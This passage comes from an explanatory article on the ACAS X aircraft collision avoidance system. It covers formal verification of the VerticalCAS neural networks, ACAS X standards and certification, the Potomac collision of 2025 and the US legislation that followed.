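3. **Limit the states.** The proof's loop invariant $\zeta_s$ describes the states in which the guarantee applies. What the network does elsewhere does not matter.
4. **Search for a violation.** A verifier looks for an input for which $\zeta_s$ is true and the network's output makes $\zeta_c$ false.
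5. **Replace the envelope.** If no such input exists, the theorem still holds with the network in place of the envelope: $\phi \rightarrow [(\alpha_g;\, \alpha_{plant})^*]\,\psi$, where $\alpha_g$ is a program that computes exactly what the network computes.

The last step works because every permitted decision preserves the invariant, whichever controller makes it. The argument holds over any length of time, and the verifier does not need to compute aircraft motion because the theorem prover's proof already covers it.

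For vertical collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues used the 2015 model for a pilot who responds immediately, with its safe region $L$. With $u$ for the advisory in force and $u'$ for the one the network selects, the condition is essentially

$$L(u) \rightarrow \big(u' = u \ \text{ or } \ L(u')\big).$$

So the network must never replace a safe advisory with an unsafe one. This is an open-loop property, like the ten that Reluplex checked, but here a proof connects it to the absence of an NMAC. The test covers all inputs in advance, whereas the 2015 proposal would have used ModelPlex to test each advisory in flight.

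### Curved conditions and linear verifiers

Neural network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the conditions that define the safe regions contain squares and products of speeds and times. Approximating the curved boundaries with straight lines makes the conditions linear, but can cause the verifier to report violations that are not real.

Suppose a network computes $y = 0.3 + \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and an output is safe if $y \ge x^2$. On this interval $x^2 \le x$, so a linear verifier can check the stricter condition $y \ge x$. It reports a violation at $x = 0.4$, where $y$ is 0.3, but the output is safe because $x^2$ is 0.16.

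The team's method, Mosaic, then checks the counterexample exactly. The ReLU is inactive at $x = 0.4$, as it is for every $x$ up to 0.5. In this region the network is $y = 0.3$ and $x^2$ is at most 0.25, so there is no violation. For $x$ above 0.5, the network is $y = 2x - 0.7$, which is also always greater than $x^2$, so the property holds.

This exact check stays manageable because it involves only the network's few inputs, with all the neurons reduced to one linear function. Mosaic also divides the inputs so that the verifier does not analyze the same region repeatedly. For the aircraft networks, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while simply expanding the formula could produce up to 39 trillion.

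### Two networks pass and six fail

The VerticalCAS networks each have 270 ReLUs, in six layers of 45. The team checked eight of the nine against an intruder in level flight, covering relative altitudes up to 8,000 ft, ownship vertical speeds up to 6,000 ft/min, and 6 to 40 seconds until the loss of horizontal separation:

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
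| Do not climb | Safe | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | – | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

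The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check, because the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples. For the six unsafe networks, the program lists every region of inputs that contains a violation. Engineers could use this list to retrain the networks or to decide when a backup controller should take over. The number of regions depends on how the network divides its input space, so it doesn't measure how much of that space is unsafe.

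In one counterexample, the previous advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network reverses it to a strengthened descent of at least 1,500 ft/min, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) follows six seconds later. Continuing the climb would have been safe, because the check covers only states in which the previous advisory is still safe to follow.

These failures do not necessarily contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS is safe against a level intruder when pilots respond promptly, because the two analyses cover different states. Their reachability analysis covers only states that can arise during an encounter, while the envelope condition applies to every state in which the previous advisory is safe, even if the networks would never have issued it there. The envelope condition also assumes that the pilot follows the new advisory forever, so some violations may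 be advisories that a later one would correct. The published counterexample regions do not separate these cases from failures that could occur in flight.

In the two successful proofs, "safe for unlimited time" means only that each advisory the network selects is safe if the pilot keeps following it. For example, if the "do not climb" network switches to a descent at 1,500 ft/min, the proof guarantees that continuing this descent is safe. But the next decision uses a different network, the one for a previous advisory to descend, and that network can select an unsafe advisory. Guaranteeing the safety of the whole loop requires a successful proof for every network that could be used.

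The check also leaves out "clear of conflict" (COC), as the 2015 proof did. No result covers the network that issues the first advisory of an encounter, and the guarantee ends if one of the other networks switches back to COC. The model still assumes perfect sensors, a pilot who responds at once and an intruder that flies straight. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend steadily, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed the check with the intruder in level flight.

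The reduction is not limited to intruders that fly straight. The same study includes a network trained to steer an airship in changing wind, with a safety condition derived from a game in which the wind is the opponent. The network performed very well on average, but the check proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. The game-based regions would be a stricter test of the VerticalCAS networks than the one six of them failed.

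## 2018 to 2026: Standards, certification and the system in service

Manufacturers build ACAS X equipment to published standards, which are separate from the builds, prototypes and research networks that the proofs and checks examined. RTCA, a US standards organization, publishes DO-385 for ACAS Xa and Xo and DO-386 for ACAS Xu. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the parallel documents ED-256 and ED-275.

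*Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (Castle, 2012) set out the FAA's plan for standardizing ACAS X and bringing it into service. The FAA would build a prototype of each variant and give its requirements and test results to RTCA and EUROCAE, which would turn them into a standard. Airlines would then adopt ACAS X because it was better than TCAS, without a new mandate like the one for TCAS. The plan also included ACAS Xp, a version for small private aircraft that would have relied entirely on ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), a system in which aircraft broadcast their own position and speed. Xp was absent from the FAA's list of variants by 2023.

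### From a standard to an approved box

RTCA's DO-385, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X)*, is dated 2 October 2018. A revision followed in 2023. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Eurocae, RTCA agencies update minimum standards for airborne collision avoidance*, EUROCAE approved its version on 21 June 2023, with changes that engineers had proposed while first implementing the system.

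A manufacturer needs approval before it can sell equipment built to such a standard. In the US, it applies under a technical standard order, in which the FAA sets the minimum performance for a type of equipment. The order for ACAS Xa and Xo, TSO-C219, took effect on 28 February 2020. More than three years later, nobody had applied for approval under it, Maggard (2023) told an FAA workshop in *Collision Avoidance Systems*. The FAA was reviewing a revised ACAS X order, TSO-C219a, that would match a planned European one. It had stopped accepting new applications under the TCAS II order in March 2022.

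European law probably explains some of this lack of interest. It required large aircraft to carry the TCAS version 7.1 logic, so an airliner with ACAS Xa could not have flown in European airspace. In *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed to change this requirement. It considered Xa validated for European airspace but had not yet assessed Xo there.

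The European Commission made the change in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025). Since March 2025, turbine-powered airplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers must have either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. The requirement does not apply to unmanned aircraft. US operating rules also accept either system, according to Maggard. In late 2024 the FAA published guidance on using ACAS in flight. NBAA (2024), the US association for business aviation, said it covers more kinds of operators than the previous guidance.

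The other variants are less far along:

| Variant | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Xa and Xo | DO-385 and ED-256, revised in 2023 | US and European rules permit Xa; no US equipment approvals by September 2023 |
| Xu | DO-386 and ED-275, available by November 2022 | In development, according to the FAA in September 2023 |
| sXu and Xr | Not confirmed | In development, according to the FAA in September 2023 |

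The November 2022 date comes from SAE's *Traffic Computer, ACAS-X, and ADS-B Functionality* (2022), an interface specification that refers to DO-386. In February 2026, the FAA issued new orders for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft and for their radars. Unmanned Airspace quotes the head of a company that develops such systems as saying that one class of radar is meant to support ACAS Xu. An order for a radar does not amount to approval of ACAS Xu.

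It remains unconfirmed whether the FAA has issued the revised order, whether any manufacturer now holds an approval for ACAS Xa, and how many aircraft carry the system in late 2026. Permission to fly with the system does not show that airlines have installed it.

### The evidence behind the approval

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency whose standards national rules follow, accepted ACAS Xa and Xo as an alternative to TCAS from November 2022. ICAO's main published evidence, cited in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), is from the safety simulation used in earlier TCAS studies. In that simulation, deploying Xa lowered the probability of an NMAC by about 20% and made unnecessary alerts and reversals rarer.

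This gain is much smaller than in the developers' earlier tests, where ACAS X cut the risk by 46 to 65% relative to TCAS. ICAO gives no reason for the difference. "Deployment" may mean a fleet in which many aircraft still carry TCAS, the encounters may have differed, or later tuning may have traded some safety for fewer alerts. Whatever the cause, the early risk ratios should not be attributed to the standardized system.

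DO-385 adds conformance tests and recommends standard test conditions and methods, so that measurements on different manufacturers' equipment are comparable. The developers prepared a flight test in 2013, but ICAO's letter to its member states mentions no particular flight test and no formal proof. The letter also gives no sign that ICAO relied on the safe regions when it accepted the system. The formal work influenced the design indirectly, when a counterexample led the developers to begin improving the timing estimates.

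The standardized system also differs from the one in the proofs. ICAO lists the codes ACAS X uses to report its advisories to the ground. They include an instruction to level off between several intruders, which the proofs of Jeannin and colleagues did not cover. The 16 advisories in those proofs included limits such as "do not descend at more than 2,000 ft/min". No code is specific to such limits, although the general code "monitor vertical speed" might include them. Anyone applying a proof for run 13 to equipment built to DO-385 would therefore first need to check it advisory by advisory.

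ICAO allows at most one reversal per intruder in an encounter when the reason for reversing is that the predicted separation is too small. The ACAS X table and the VerticalCAS proof for pilots who respond late have similar limits.

### What counts as a failure

Equipment approval depends on how bad a failure would be. Orders for TCAS up to 2016 listed only one failure, the loss of the whole function. According to Maggard, the FAA tightened this partly because of a 2006 collision over Brazil between a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet. The Embraer's pilots had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were off, so neither aircraft received an advisory.

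The order for ACAS Xa now distinguishes three failures:

| Failure | Meaning | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Missing advisory | None comes, or it comes late, although there is a threat | Hazardous |
| Incorrect advisory | The pilot receives a wrong instruction | Hazardous |
| False advisory | The pilot receives an instruction without a real threat | Major |

Software must meet Level B of DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, if its failure could cause a missing or incorrect advisory without warning the crew. Level B is the second strictest of five levels. The FAA accepts higher failure probabilities here than it usually would for Level B, because pilots can also look out of the window and controllers can separate the aircraft.

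These categories don't cover every bad advisory, because DO-178C concerns whether software meets its requirements, not whether the required behavior is safe. If the ACAS X standard itself prescribed the "do not climb" advisory that turned a harmless encounter into an NMAC in run 13, a box that issued it would meet its software requirements. The people who develop and evaluate the logic are responsible for finding such a fault before a manufacturer writes any software.

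### Table or network

Public descriptions of the standardized system do not make clear whether it stores its scores in tables or in neural networks. Maggard calls it an "optimized resolution logic", which could describe either. In AVweb's *FAA Advisory Circular Opens The Door For TCAS Upgrade*, a business aviation representative describes ACAS X as processing hundreds of scenarios through a Monte Carlo simulation. That sounds more like the developers' tests of the logic than the table lookup in the published prototypes.

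ACAS Xa more likely uses tables than neural networks, since simple compression had worked well for its tables. It is less clear which ACAS Xu uses, because its early table was much larger. The popularity of the 45 prototype networks among researchers is not evidence that any aircraft flies with them.

DO-385 allows some differences in implementation. A manufacturer has to meet every requirement on working with other aircraft's systems, but it may depart from other requirements that merely reflect the original implementation if it shows that its alternative performs equally well. A network could in principle qualify for Xa this way, though producing the evidence would be hard.

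### Why a network is harder to certify

Under DO-178C, developers trace each piece of software to a requirement, test it against that requirement, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. A table fits this scheme well. The program that reads it is short, and its requirement is simply to interpolate the scores and return the best advisory. The table itself is data, which a computer can compare with the reference copy entry by entry.

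The program that runs a neural network is even shorter, but the weights determine the network's behavior. One of the prototype networks has 13,305 weights and constants, and none has its own requirement, so a reviewer can't judge whether a particular weight is right.

Measuring coverage doesn't help much either. At Level B, tests must make every decision in the code come out both true and false. In a network of ReLUs, the only interesting decision is whether a neuron's input is positive. If all neurons share the same code, a single test in which one neuron is active and another inactive exercises both outcomes. But that test covers only one of the network's $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

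Retraining a network to repair one advisory can alter its scores anywhere, while changing one entry of an interpolated table affects only the cells around it. After retraining, the developers would have to repeat all their tests. They would also have to show that rounding on the aircraft's computer does not change any advisory.

All of this makes it much easier to compare the installed logic with the approved logic, as existing software rules require, but it does not make a table safe. EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE have worked jointly on separate guidance for machine learning in aircraft.

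### A network with a table or a check behind it

Researchers have used ACAS Xu and its imitations to try out ways around the problem. Christensen and colleagues, for example, use safety nets to replace the vague requirement that the network resemble the table with a requirement that the two agree at every grid point, which a finite test can establish.

Combining this with Bak and Tran's idea of rounding the inputs would go further. The early Xu table uses the scores of the nearest grid point anyway. If the aircraft also rounded each state to that point before running the network, agreement at the grid points would mean agreement everywhere. The test would be affordable. Running a network once at each of the table's 120 million points takes about

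$$120{,}000{,}000 \times 13{,}305 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{12}$$

multiplications and additions, which a modern desktop computer can do within minutes.

The safety nets store corrected advisories, but the complete ACAS Xu needs scores, which it averages and combines with online costs. A network can give the right advisory at every grid point and still have slightly wrong scores, and averaging those scores may produce a different advisory. Correcting every score would mean storing most of the table again.

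Another approach is to check the network's advisories at runtime. A small program tests each advisory against a proven condition before the pilot or autopilot receives it. Developers could then concentrate the strictest scrutiny on that program. Its safety condition would not depend on how the network works, and nobody would need to prove that the network matches a table.

ACAS Xu lacks a proven condition for checking turns against a moving aircraft, because Adler and Jeannin's proven region for turns covers only a stationary obstacle. Conditions exist for climbs and descents, but if the program blocked the network's output wherever no advisory meets them, it could cause the kind of missing advisory that the FAA classifies as hazardous.

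### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet operating as American Airlines Flight 5342 and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the collision to systemic problems in airspace design, safety oversight by the FAA and the Army, air traffic control procedures and collision avoidance technology (Ryan, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, 2026). The Army's investigation found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

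The jet's collision avoidance system worked as designed. It gave no instruction to climb or descend because the aircraft were too low, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS program, testified at an NTSB hearing in July 2025 that both TCAS and ACAS Xa would have issued only a traffic alert. To get a resolution advisory, he said, "you'd have to lower the inhibits", according to FlightGlobal.

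An inhibit is a rule that blocks advisories near the ground. ICAO's reporting codes for ACAS X show its stages:

| Code | Blocked |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Strengthened descents |
| 2 | All descents |
| 3 | All resolution advisories |

The system uses the aircraft's own radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, to select the stage. ICAO's rules allow only traffic alerts below a nominal 1,000 ft.

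Descents are blocked because the aircraft could soon reach the ground. From 1,000 ft, that would take 40 seconds at 1,500 ft/min and 24 seconds at 2,500 ft/min. The last stage also blocks climbs, probably to avoid disruptive false alarms. Aircraft near an airport routinely pass close to one another on purpose, and an unnecessary climb would make a landing aircraft break off its approach.

The inhibits are separate from the optimized logic. Height above the ground is not among the variables of the run 13 table, so the table could not contain them. The crew of Flight 5342 would not have received an advisory even if every advisory in the table had been provably safe. Lowering the inhibits would change the specification and require new simulations with realistic traffic close to runways, like those that exposed the unwanted alerts on parallel approaches.

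Equipping the helicopter is more promising. Suchy presented a simulation in which it carried a prototype of ACAS Xr, the version for rotorcraft, and its crew would have received a traffic alert 73 seconds before the collision. Suchy said the prototype significantly reduced the risk without any change to TCAS or Xa, but FlightGlobal gives no figure for the reduction. An alert this early leaves ample time to look for the other aircraft, but it gives no instructions on where to fly, and pilots may look at the wrong aircraft. The early alert therefore does not prove that Xr would have prevented the collision.

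The NTSB simulated different equipment, called ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's broadcasts, shows them on a display and can sound an alert. The jet's crew would have been warned 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*. The Xr and ADS-B In results come from separate simulations with different alerting rules, so they don't show that Xr is better. Unlike ADS-B In, a full collision avoidance system can also tell pilots how to maneuver and can coordinate those instructions with the other aircraft.

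### What Congress is deciding

US legislation after the accident has focused on ADS-B In. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed the competing ALERT Act in April 2026. On 17 November 2026, leading lawmakers announced an agreement in principle to require aircraft that must already broadcast their position to receive other aircraft's broadcasts as well. The Senate's bill had set a deadline of 31 December 2031 for this requirement.

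The agreement was not yet law in early December. AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* reported in November that lawmakers had no bill text. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reported that they had still not settled the rules for military aircraft when the Army postponed its return to training flights near the airport.

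ACAS X has a smaller place in this legislation. A year after the collision, FlightGlobal reported that a pending proposal would press the FAA to develop a plan for widespread adoption of ACAS X. It is unconfirmed whether the November agreement includes that provision. Even if it does, neither an adoption plan nor an ADS-B In requirement would oblige airlines to replace TCAS with ACAS X.

In November 2026, the US National Academies recommended speeding up work on standards and certification for helicopter collision avoidance, in a review commissioned by Congress. According to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), the reviewers want installation to become mandatory once certified systems are available, starting with helicopters that fly near airplanes in congested airspace around airports.
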